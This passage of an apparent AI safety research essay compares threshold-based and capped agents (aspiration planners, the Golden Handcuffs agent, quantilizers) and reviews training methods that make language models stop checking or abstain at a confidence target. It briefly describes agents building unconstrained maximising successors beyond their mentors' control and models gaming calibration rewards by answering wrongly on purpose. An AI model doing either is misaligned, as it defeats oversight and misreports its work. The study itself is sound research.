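| 0.999 | 0.00001 |

The better things are going, the more cautious the agent becomes, because it has less to gain and still has as much to lose. This depends on the cap, because if the scheme could bring a reward of 100 instead of 1, the agent would accept almost a 50% chance of −99. A capped broomstick without the fear of −L also avoids large gambles, but it has only one cauldron to lose, so it would accept a risk roughly a hundred times as high.

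The agent avoids novelty because of its prior, the credences it starts with. The design builds on AIXI, an idealized mathematical agent that gives some credence to every world a computer program could simulate, and more to those with shorter programs. Some of these worlds match everything the agent has seen but give a reward of −L forever once some event E happens for the first time. Good experience can't count against such a world, since E has never happened. If the agent gives such a world a probability of 1 in 1,024 when E occurs, the agent's value is then at most 1 − (L + 1)/1,024. If L is at least 2,047, that value is −1 or lower, and a mentor takes over.

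The safety theorem turns this into a general guarantee. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises E. If

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that doesn't depend on E, the maximising part of the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. If E describes a catastrophe and the mentors never cause it, the agent won't either. The mentors don't need to recognise every catastrophe in advance. They only need to know something safe to do when they take over.

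An agent could be as safe as its mentors just by always deferring to them. The capability theorem shows that this agent also learns to do well. It follows a mentor for a while at random moments to see what works. Over the first T steps, the number of steps at which it does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε) for any small positive ε, so the proportion of such steps tends to zero.

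That can take a very long time. Under the proof's schedule, the agent starts following a mentor at step t with probability t^(−1/3) and continues for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the weight it gives each step relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99, mentors would be in control about 70% of the time around the millionth step and about 26% around the billionth.

### Do the handcuffs stop the checking?

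Even with the handcuffs, the agent still has a reason to dip the stick if doing so is familiar, free and slightly useful, because it expects a little more reward from checking, as any maximiser would. The handcuffs restrain unusual ways of checking. Suppose the broomstick's credence is 0.99 and it is considering a new sensor as accurate as the dipstick. The sensor is worth about 0.0089, so with L at 99 the broomstick rejects it if the chance of disaster is above roughly 0.00009. After one passed check, the sensor would be worth only a tenth as much, so the acceptable risk would also fall to about a tenth.

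The safety theorem also appears to limit repeated checks of a familiar kind. "Six dips in a row" is a simple event, so if the mentors never dip six times in a row and L is large enough, the agent will never do so either, even if dipping carries no penalty. The agent has no success threshold or explicit limit on checks, but its limit comes from the mentors' habits.

This limit weakens if the mentors break it often enough. Ebtekar and Cohen show that the maximising part can't cause the nth occurrence of E unless n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L × 2^(−K(E) − C′), where C′ is another constant. If the right-hand side is 1,000, the maximising part can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences. From the 37th on, the theorem no longer rules out its causing six dips in a row regularly.

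The same caution blocks useful checks. An agent that needs a new instrument to detect hairline cracks may refuse to try one until a mentor has. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that the agent can't tell good novelty from bad, so the guarantee may also prevent it from achieving simple outcomes that its mentors can't. A larger L makes the agent both safer and more restricted. Each extra bit needed to describe a catastrophe doubles the required L and the proof's upper bound on how often the agent must hand over control for safety.

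### Quantilizers

The quantilizer limits how hard an agent selects among its options and has no success threshold. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. The agent starts from a base distribution, such as how often people would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from, say, the top 10%, weighting each action by its base probability. No action can then become more than ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected amount of any hidden harm is at most ten times what the base distribution would have caused. If surer plans always rank higher, a broomstick built this way would check about as much as the most careful tenth of people. It still favours checking, but only within the range of what people do. If one person in 10,000 would make a thousand checks, the broomstick does so with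 a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

### Comparing the designs

| | Aspiration-based planner | Golden Handcuffs agent | Quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason to keep checking | None once the goal is met | Remains for familiar checks | Remains, within the base distribution |
| What has to be right | The model's probabilities | The mentors' behaviour | The base distribution |
| Can a computer run it? | Yes, if the world is small | No | Yes, if the world is small |
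| Protection against a maximising successor | Only if its limits rule one out | Only if building one is a simple, unprecedented event | Only if people rarely build one |

The aspiration-based planner depends most on its model of the world. If public transport reaches the market half the time instead of two times in three, the apple robot brings home 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5, and the algorithm does not correct the error. A broomstick that plans for a 95% chance of success with a faulty model has the same problem. Its guarantee applies to the real chance of success only if its credences are calibrated.

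The Golden Handcuffs agent can start with badly wrong beliefs, as long as its prior gives the true world a nonzero probability. The lower that probability, the longer the agent may take to learn. The proofs depend instead on the mentors avoiding catastrophe, even when they take over in a situation that the maximising part of the agent created. Ebtekar and Cohen say that researchers still need to study how feasible this is.

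A quantilizer's limit on the probability of any one action follows from how the agent samples, so it holds even if the agent's utility estimates are worthless. A guarantee about overall performance needs further assumptions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) divides performance into a stated reward and a hidden part that the designer forgot to specify. If the hidden part can never be positive and lowers the human demonstrators' performance by at most k on average, it lowers the performance of an agent that picks from the top fraction q by at most k/q on average. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

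Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. They did better than agents trained to maximise the stated reward on all three, but somewhat worse than plain imitation on two, including a pinball game that was the only task where the guarantee applied. The trained networks only approximated the distribution in the theorem, so a real system can differ from the agent in the proof.

Both planners that a computer can run need a world with a manageable number of states. The aspiration-based algorithm's preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which is fast for a planning method. But if each state is a record of readings, the number of states grows quickly. Twenty checks with two possible readings each give about a million records, unless the planner can summarise them. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives an algorithm that computes a quantilizing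 policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing isn't fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation in finite MDPs. No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent exactly, because no program can compute its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but a proof about the ideal agent wouldn't automatically cover the approximation.

The designs handle the self-modification problem differently. An aspiration-based agent with an upper limit of 0.97 on its success probability can't always delegate its task to a maximiser, because that would exceed the limit. But it could use a maximiser 95% of the time and do nothing otherwise. Heitzig's group largely sets the problem aside by assuming that engineers hard-code the decision algorithm and keep it separate from whatever the agent learns.

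Ebtekar and Cohen warn that their agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. The safety theorem should rule this out if building a successor is a simple event that has never happened before. It offers less protection when mentors write and launch programs every day, because it may take a long description to distinguish a dangerous program from the ordinary ones.

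A quantilizer can be unlikely to build a maximiser without trying to preserve its own design. According to MIRI, a quantilizer that considers delegating to a maximiser bizarre will avoid it, even if the maximiser would score higher. Arbital likewise counts it as progress that a quantilizer isn't indifferent to rewriting itself into a maximiser. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its way of choosing when it improves itself or builds new agents, but this is compatible with the other two claims.

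The protection also weakens with repetition. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of launching a maximiser at each decision, a quantilizer that picks from the top 10% might have a chance of up to one in 100,000. Over 100,000 separate decisions, it could launch one maximiser on average.

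## Training a threshold through rewards

Heitzig's planner and the Golden Handcuffs agent follow decision rules that their designers wrote. Developers of language models mostly rely on reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a task many times, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and the training procedure makes better-rewarded behaviour more likely. To train a model to treat a 95% chance of success as good enough, a developer needs a reward that favours doing so.

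### Why paying for success isn't enough

Let q be the probability that an attempt succeeds. If a success earns r₁ and a failure earns r₀, the expected reward is

r₀ + q(r₁ − r₀).

The expected reward is a straight line in q. If success earns more than failure, raising q from 0.95 to 0.96 adds exactly as much reward as raising it from 0.50 to 0.51. So no choice of r₁ and r₀ can reproduce a threshold agent's score, min(q, t), which stops rising once q reaches t.

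*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves a more general result about rewards that give a single number to each action in each state. If a standard ranks an agent's policies by combining several scores, such a reward can produce the same ranking only when the standard amounts to a weighted sum of those scores. One standard in the paper ranks policies by their worst score, which is min(q, t) if one score is q and the other is always t. Another ranks policies by q up to a threshold and, above it, by a different score, which could be low effort. No single reward reproduces either ranking, except in degenerate cases such as a task in which every policy falls on the same side of the threshold.

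The result requires the reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment often fails to find the best one. Skalse and Abate note that if only the best policy matters, every fixed, non-random policy has some reward that favours it. A developer could then reward the broomstick for pouring eight buckets and halting. But the developer would first have to work out that eight buckets give a 96% chance of success, which is a calculation the broomstick was meant to do.

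### Paying for a success rate

A developer can get around this limit by rewarding the success rate over many attempts, penalizing extra work, or rewarding a decision that depends on the model's confidence.

Suppose the developer runs the broomstick in batches of 20 attempts and rewards each full cauldron up to the nineteenth. A slight increase in the success rate q then raises the expected reward by only 1 − q¹⁹ times as much as it would without the limit. The table compares this with batches of 100 in which the developer rewards at most 95 full cauldrons.

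| Probability of success, q | Incentive left, 20 attempts | Incentive left, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 86% | 97% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 0.3% |

A broomstick that succeeds 95% of the time still has unlucky batches, so it keeps some incentive to raise its success rate above 0.95. Larger batches come closer to a true threshold, but all the attempts in a batch share one reward, which gives little information about which attempts were careless.

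Bandit researchers already use a measure with this shape. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* describes Michel and Ortner's "S-regret", which adds up how far the chosen options fall short of a level S and ignores any surplus. S-regret is used to compare algorithms, though, not as a reward they learn from. A designer can also leave the payoffs unchanged and put the threshold in the learning rule. For example, the "policy satisficing" model in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) picks options at random until one option's average payoff passes the model's aspiration level.

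Heitzig supervised a 2023 project to extend this approach to longer tasks. It adapted Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent learns to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. An ordinary Q-learner takes the action with the highest estimate, but the adapted agents chose actions so that the expected total reward would equal a target.

Setting the target was difficult. In the simplest version, the agent aimed at every step for a fixed fraction λ of the way between the lowest and highest estimates. In one small world this produced an expected total of 20λ², so an agent aiming halfway earned an average of 5 out of a possible 20. Another version subtracted each reward from the target as it arrived. An agent with a target of 10 might receive 15 at the first step and then need −5, which its world didn't offer.

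Rescaling the target to fit what is still achievable solves both problems in theory, and the group's later proofs rely on it. But it requires accurate value estimates, whereas an ordinary Q-learner only has to give the best action the highest estimate. Early in training, the adapted agent's estimates were too low, so it took maximising actions whatever its target. The method looked promising on bandit problems but did poorly in more complex environments. In two of the test environments, rescaling needed about a million training steps to match the cruder subtraction rule.

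### Charging for further work

A capped maximiser has a stopping point q* if each check carries a penalty. A developer can build in such a penalty by discounting the reward, so that a success is worth less the later it comes. However, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training of language models sets the discount factor γ to 1, which means no discounting. If the only reward is for a correct final answer, the model then gets the same reward whether it gives that answer after a hundred words or ten thousand.

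With γ below 1, another check is worthwhile only if γ times the chance of success after the check is greater than the chance of success now. The broomstick with a credence of 0.99 can raise its chance of success to 0.9989 by checking, and repairing if necessary. If each check multiplies the reward by 0.999, the first check is worthwhile, because 0.999 × 0.9989 is about 0.998, which is greater than 0.99. If that check passes, the credence rises to 0.99899. A second check would raise the chance of success to 0.99989, which the discount reduces to 0.99889, so the broomstick stops. It behaves almost exactly as it did with a penalty of 0.001 per check.

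A very weak discount removes only the checks that achieve nothing. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that when γ is close enough to 1, the best policy has the shortest expected length among the policies that maximise the probability of success. Such a policy keeps every check that helps, however slightly. In the paper's experiments on mathematics problems, discounting the reward for correctness made responses substantially shorter with no loss of accuracy. The discount has to be stronger to make a model give up small gains in certainty as well.

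*ProCredit* (2026) examines the same effect in agents that act over many turns. With discounting, a turn that doesn't change the task, such as a check that finds nothing wrong, delays every later reward, so a longer run gets less credit than a shorter one that succeeded equally well. Discounting shortened the agents' runs on tasks at all three levels of difficulty. When it applied only to groups of attempts that had all succeeded, the results for a 9-billion-parameter model were intermediate, while those for a 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed.

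Discounting reduces the incentive to keep verifying, but it applies only to the work that the training procedure counts, as does a limit on the number of checks.

### Explicit confidence targets

Most work on training language models to respect a threshold concerns whether to answer a question. Tests usually give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model never loses points by guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. They proposed telling the model in the prompt how confident it must be to answer, and setting the penalty for mistakes to match that threshold.

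Let p be the required confidence and q the probability that the model's answer is right. The model gets 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. The expected reward for answering is

q × 1 − (1 − q) × p/(1 − p) = (q − p)/(1 − p).

The expected score from answering is positive when q is above p and negative when q is below it, so the model does best by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds the target. A target of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, and a target of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9. (For 0.75, Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3.) With a target of 0.9, the expected score from answering is 0.5 if the model is 95% likely to be right and −1 if it is 80% likely.

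A model that followed this rule perfectly would be right in at least a proportion p of its answers, and usually more, because its confidence in many of them would be well above p. Kalai and colleagues call following the rule behavioural calibration. The model has to act on its confidence but doesn't have to state it. They argue that one model could be the best at every threshold if the prompt states the threshold. Otherwise, the model has to guess how cautious to be.

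### A failed attempt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried training a model directly on this reward in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They call the method Explicit Risk Thresholding (ERT). They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a set of mathematics problems. For each problem, they drew a random threshold between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt and applied the matching penalty.

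The model learned to abstain more, but its rates of refusal and error on a mathematics competition were about the same whichever threshold the prompt contained. It refused too often even at a threshold of 0, where it had nothing to lose by guessing, and it still made mistakes at a threshold of 1. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the random thresholds, which they thought made the training signal too noisy. Another group had argued that a single model lacks the capacity to serve every attitude to risk.

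*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler explanation, based on the arithmetic of the training method. Wu and colleagues had used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and compares them. It subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the response.

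Suppose the model gives eight answers, six right and two wrong. Each wrong answer gets −1 if the target is 0.5 and −9 if it is 0.9.

| | Target 0.5 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for a right answer | 1 | 1 |
| Reward for a wrong answer | −1 | −9 |
| Group average | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Standard deviation | 0.87 | 4.33 |
| Advantage of a right answer | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Advantage of a wrong answer | −1.73 | −1.73 |

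The penalty is nine times as large, but dividing by the standard deviation cancels the difference. This is because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. The same happens in any group with only two kinds of outcome, such as wrong answers and abstentions. If all the responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero. Only groups with right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve some information about the target. Such groups were rare and became rarer as training went on. Doubling the group size to 16 didn't solve the problem.

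### The repair

The method that He and colleagues propose, RLEC, subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Wrong answers at high targets now have a much larger effect, as intended, but the penalty grows without limit as p approaches 1. A few mistakes at high targets can then dominate training and make it unstable. To control this, RLEC multiplies every reward by (1 − p)ᵇ:

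| Outcome | Reward | At b = 0 | At b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | (1 − p)ᵇ | 1 | 1 − p |
| Wrong answer | −p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ | −p/(1 − p) | −p |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This multiplies all three rewards for a given target by the same positive number, so the best decision is still to answer when q is above p. It does change how much each target contributes to training. RLEC raises b steadily from 0 to 1, so the model gets a strong signal about the targets early on and more stable updates later.

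The experiments used two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters. The training set had 15,000 mathematics problems and 15,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs, some of which the experimenters had removed. A tenth of the prompts had a target of 0, and the rest had targets drawn at random from 0 to 0.9. He and colleagues then tested the models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, factual knowledge and science.

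This time the model responded to the target. As the target p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Both rates barely changed under ERT or ordinary training. In a test on competition mathematics with targets 0.01 apart, abstention rose steadily with the target, even outside the training range, up to 0.95. As the target first began to rise, the model mostly withheld wrong answers and kept nearly all the right ones.

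An accuracy of 81% is still well short of a 90% target. The shortfall comes mainly from obscure factual questions. On one such benchmark, the larger model got about 8% right when it had to answer every question, and its accuracy fell short of the targets by an average of 37 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics it never fell short. The larger model's average shortfall was 0.1 points when all the questions were pooled, compared with 4.5 for ordinary training, but pooling gives more weight to benchmarks with more questions. When the eight benchmarks were weighted equally, the shortfalls were 8.3 and 13.0 points, respectively.

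Further experiments support the explanation of ERT's failure. When He and colleagues restored division by the standard deviation in RLEC, the abstention curves for different targets nearly overlapped again. With b fixed at 0, the curves separated early, but the abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 0.5, the curves took about 400 training steps to separate clearly, and with b fixed at 1 they never did.

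The case for the schedule itself is weaker. Fixing b at 0.5 ended with accuracy slightly closer to the targets. He and colleagues preferred the schedule mainly because it preserved more of the model's ability to answer hard mathematics questions. They trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

### Why the target doesn't end the checking

RLEC shows that training can make a language model use a success-probability threshold to decide whether to answer. The training doesn't make the model indifferent to extra certainty above the threshold. The table compares the best expected reward under a target of 0.9, using the original rewards, with a threshold agent's score.

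| Probability of being right, q | Explicit confidence target | Threshold agent, min(q, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 (abstain) | 0.50 |
| 0.80 | 0 (abstain) | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Under the explicit confidence target, every increase in q above 0.9 raises the model's expected reward, whereas the threshold agent's score doesn't increase with extra certainty in that range. A small increase below 0.9 has no effect on the reward because the model abstains anyway.

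It pays more than it would without a target. The gap between the rewards for a right answer and a wrong one is

1 + p/(1 − p) = 1/(1 − p),

which is 10 for a target of 0.9 and 100 for a target of 0.99. Suppose the broomstick has to report either that the cauldron is full or that it isn't sure, with a credence of 0.99 and the usual check and repair. The check raises its chance of success by 0.00891, so its value is 0.00891 times the gap. The last column assumes that each check costs 0.001 and that all of them pass.

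| Target p | Gap at b = 0 | Value of the first check | Checks made |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0089 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.018 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.089 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.89 | 3 |

A target of 0.9 has the same effect on checking as cutting the penalty for each check to a tenth. At b = 1, the gap is (1 − p) + p = 1 for every target, and the first check is worth 0.0089 in every row. RLEC's schedule, which He and colleagues chose for other reasons, ends at b = 1. By the end of training, a high target therefore no longer makes each of these checks more valuable, but the ordinary incentive to check remains.

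The option to abstain also gives the model a new reason to check its work, because a failed check is now useful even when the model can't fix the problem. Suppose the well is dry, the broomstick's credence is 0.80 and the target is 0.9. Without a check, it should abstain, which earns 0. The usual check will pass with probability 0.82, and in 0.02 of all cases it will pass wrongly. If the broomstick reports "full" only after a pass, its expected reward is 0.80 − 0.02 × 9 = 0.62 at b = 0. Under a plain reward for success, the same check would not increase its expected reward.

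A different set of options wouldn't produce the missing bend. If the reward depends only on the option chosen and whether the answer is right, each option, such as answering, abstaining or claiming to be 70% sure, has an expected reward that is a straight line in q. A model that always picks the best option follows the highest of these lines at each value of q. The slope can increase as q rises but can't decrease, so once the expected reward starts rising, it can't level off. A real threshold therefore requires a reward that depends on something besides the outcome, such as a penalty for work or a success rate measured over many attempts.

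One of He and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this. Their main experiments limited each response to 4,096 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. When they raised the limit for the larger model to about 16,000, its responses became much longer, and its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 27% to 39% when it had to answer every question. At a target of 0.9, it abstained less on mathematics problems than it had under the lower limit. The reward gave it no incentive to stop once it was 90% sure. The experiment doesn't separate checking from other reasoning, so it can't show how much of the extra length was checking.

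### Rewards for stating confidence accurately

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and let an outside program apply the threshold. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to do this with a method called RLCR. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence, the reward is

y − (c − y)².

The first term rewards correctness. The second is a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, which penalises confident mistakes and hesitant right answers. Damani and colleagues prove that the expected reward is highest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states the true probability that this answer is correct.

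The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. After ordinary training, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points. RLCR cut this gap to 3 points with almost the same accuracy, 62.1% against 63.0%. On six unfamiliar datasets, the average gap was 21 points with RLCR, compared with 46 for ordinary training and 40 for the untrained model. A program that stopped an agent when its stated confidence reached 95% might therefore work well on tasks like those in training and badly on others.

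RLCR in effect trains the model for every explicit confidence target at once. Wu and colleagues arrived at the same formula as RLCR by averaging the reward for an explicit target over all possible thresholds. Work by He and colleagues shows that if a program abstains whenever the stated confidence is below the target p, the RLCR reward is exactly twice the average of the b = 1 reward over all values of p from 0 to 1.

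It also rewards extra certainty at every level. If the model states its true probability q, its expected reward is

q × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − q) × q² = q².

The model gains more from another point of confidence when it is already surer. Going from 50% to 55% sure adds 0.0525, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.0925.

A designer can't drop the term that rewards correctness. With the Brier score alone, a model that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.21 if it states its confidence honestly. It could instead get a perfect score of 0 by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and show that it can happen selectively on practical datasets.

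To prevent it, they require the expected reward for an honest report to rise with the true probability of success, a condition they call "best effort". This conflicts with a success-probability threshold, which needs the reward to stop rising at t. The condition makes sense for a model that answers questions, where the main danger is a deliberately worse answer. It is less clearly right for a broomstick that might flood a workshop to raise its probability of success from 0.99 to 0.999.

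### Shorter reasoning from confidence training

Training a model to recognise its own confidence can make it stop sooner even if it isn't rewarded for stopping sooner. Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop*, interrupted reasoning models partway through a problem and made them give a trial answer. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to that answer's tokens. On competition problems, one model wrote a median of 1,766 more tokens after this measure first reached 0.95, though the extra reasoning improved its accuracy very little on average.

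Hosseini and colleagues then trained models on 600 competition problems to predict this number at intermediate points in their own reasoning. The training didn't reward short reasoning or even correct answers. Afterwards the models reasoned as usual, without stating a confidence. Even so, four models from different families produced 10% to 19% fewer tokens on average across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and coding. Their average accuracies changed by about one percentage point or less.

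The confidence labels seem to matter. Training with the correct labels reduced two models' token counts by about 12% and 10%. When the experimenters shuffled the labels among the training examples, the first model's count stayed the same and the second's rose by 4%. Labels that recorded only whether the trial answer was right had weak or opposite effects.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a trained threshold, because nobody chose a value of t. The measure of confidence also isn't calibrated, so 0.95 on its scale doesn't mean a 95% chance of being right. Nor does the experiment show why the models stopped sooner. Enforcing a cutoff from outside was riskier. When a program in the same study ended one model's reasoning at high confidence, the model used 86% fewer tokens on a set of coding problems, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 47%. After confidence training, the same model used 10% fewer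 tokens and got 91% right.

### Training the decision to stop

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, trained models to decide when to stop. In their main experiment, a simulated doctor questions a simulated patient. After each answer, the model decides whether to continue or stop, and when it stops, a separate model makes a diagnosis. The goal is to maximise the expected value of γᵗ × r, where t is now the number of steps taken and r is the quality of the diagnosis.

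Under this goal, the decision depends on how much the next question is likely to help. Suppose γ is 0.95 and the diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right. A question that would raise this to 70% is worth asking, because 0.95 × 0.70 is 0.665, which is more than 0.60, but one that would raise it only to 62% isn't, because 0.95 × 0.62 is 0.589. Unlike an agent with a 95% stopping rule, a model that followed this goal would also stop at a 20% chance of being right if no further question could help.

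CaRT fine-tunes the model on pairs of nearly identical conversations rather than optimising this formula directly. In one conversation, the last answer raises the diagnostic success rate by at least 50 percentage points, and the correct decision is to stop. In the other, a less useful question and answer replace the last exchange, the success rate is below 30%, and the correct decision is to continue. Another language model writes a short explanation of each decision, and the trained model learns to produce such explanations before it decides.

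The pairs are meant to keep the model from learning shortcuts. When Liu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on ordinary examples, it learned to stop more often as conversations got longer, regardless of what the patient had said. With the paired examples, its stopping rate jumped at the points where the diagnosis became much more reliable. The full method produced more accurate diagnoses than asking every patient a fixed number of questions equal to the method's average. Its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which weren't in the training data, while the untrained model and the one trained on ordinary examples did worse than the fixed number. On competition mathematics, a similar procedure gave higher accuracy with fewer tokens.

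Liu and colleagues also tried a threshold on stated confidence. They trained a model to predict the diagnostic success rate and stopped it when its prediction reached 80%. This worked slightly better than training on ordinary examples alone. Adding confidence predictions to the full method made no significant difference, which suggests that the model had already learned most of the same information from the paired examples and explanations.

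A variant with reinforcement learning comes closest to training a success-probability threshold. The model received +1 for stopping when the measured success rate was at least 0.5 or for continuing when it was lower, and −1 for the opposite decision. Once the rate reached 0.5, asking another question earned −1, however much the answer might have improved the diagnosis. The reward avoids the straight-line limit because it depends on a success rate, not on the result of a single diagnosis. The trained model performed well, but its conversations tended to be longer than those of the version without reinforcement learning.

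The model also had little opportunity to manipulate the evidence, since a separate model asked the questions and another made the diagnoses. An agent that chose its own checks would have more opportunity. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would require more trials for each label, because it takes on the order of a hundred to tell a 95% success rate from a 90% one with reasonable confidence. With a saved conversation, the developer can run those trials by repeating the diagnosis. For the broomstick, the developer would need a simulator that could restart with the cauldron filled to any level.

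## How current models check their work and decide to stop

A language-model agent asked to fix a bug will usually run a few tests, report that it has finished and stop. In the 2026 forum post *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals?*, Jemal Young argued that the story of the sorcerer's apprentice is therefore a poor guide to real systems. Young doubted that uncertainty about success would give a model open-ended goals, because current models behave like satisficers and don't seem to reason about minimising uncertainty.

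One commenter replied that models stop because they work less well as their context fills up and learn little from what is in it. The commenter expected a much more capable model with the same values to start maximising.

Both arguments go beyond the evidence, because several kinds of agent stop. A capped maximiser with a penalty of 0.001 per check halts after one passed check, so it can look just like a satisficer. An experimenter has to change the agents' situation and see whether their stopping points change to tell them apart.

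| Change | Capped maximiser, free checks | Capped maximiser, costly checks | Stopping rule at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence passes 95% | Keeps checking | Stops once a check isn't worth its cost | Stops |
| Checks become more expensive | Starts to economise | Checks less | No change |
| Checks can't find the remaining faults | Has no reason to check | Stops | Continues if still below 95% |
| More time is available | Uses it if checks still help | Little change | Little change |

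### Confidence and the decision to answer

A threshold agent needs an internal estimate of its chance of being right, and the estimate has to affect what it does. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for both. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. Then they asked the questions again with a fifth option, to abstain.

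GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The threshold is blurred, since on the fitted curve the model still abstains about 27% of the time when its confidence is 20 points above that level and still answers about 27% of the time when it is 20 points below. The level probably depends on the prompt, which included a warning that it was better to be safe than sorry.

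To test whether confidence causes abstention, the experimenters altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its activations over 25 questions where it strongly preferred an answer to abstaining, then subtracted the average over 25 questions where the preference was weak. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions should make the model act more confident, and subtracting it should make the model act less confident. Without intervention, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. The largest subtraction raised this rate to 66.5%, and the largest addition lowered it to 7.0%.

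A statistical analysis attributed 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a choice. The two shares are not cleanly separated, because the measure of confidence includes the probability of the abstention option and so overlaps with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The experiment shows that an internal signal controls abstention, but that signal may partly be a general inclination to abstain.

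Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which the experimenters varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the threshold literally. With the threshold at only about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%, as if a mistake were much worse than a needless abstention. Gemma barely responded to the original instruction, so the experimenters had to find a wording that worked.

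### Checking more when unsure

Abstaining is a way of giving up, so these results don't show how long an unsure model would keep checking. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) address that question more directly in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*. They sampled ten answers to each problem in a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and fine-tuned two small models to state, after answering, what percentage of the ten had been right. The training included no examples of checking and didn't reward it.

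Afterwards, the larger, 3-billion-parameter model checked its own work in 20% of its answers, up from under 1.5%. The checks were concentrated in answers where it stated low confidence. At the lowest confidence level, its answers were nearly five times as long as the original model's. It is unclear whether low confidence caused the checking. The model states its confidence at the end, so a check that found a problem could have lowered the confidence, or a hard problem could have caused both the check and the low confidence.

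Hosseini and colleagues also trained models to predict their own confidence, but their models wrote less afterwards, while the 3-billion-parameter model's answers to grade-school problems here became 27% longer on average. The two results are compatible if this kind of training shifts checking to where it is useful. Hosseini's reasoning models had been continuing long after they were confident, whereas these small models had hardly been checking their work.

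### Rechecking correct work

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, check their work a great deal. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined how four of these models solved problems from four mathematics benchmarks, using GPT-5 to label each step. Steps in which a model reflected on its own reasoning often made up about a third or more of the total. Some of these steps changed the strategy, while others, called rechecks, re-examined an intermediate result. About 85–95% of the rechecks only confirmed the earlier work.

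All four models had their highest share of reflective steps on MATH500, which is easier than the AIME competition problems. An agent that checked more where it was likely to be wrong would show the opposite pattern. But solutions to harder problems may be longer, so the total number of checks could still be higher on AIME.

A check that nearly always confirms the answer can still be worth making. The broomstick's first check passes about 99% of the time, yet it is worth making as long as the penalty for it is below 0.0089. If one recheck in ten catches a mistake that would have made the answer wrong, each recheck is worth a tenth of a right answer on average, which is a hundred times the penalty of 0.001.

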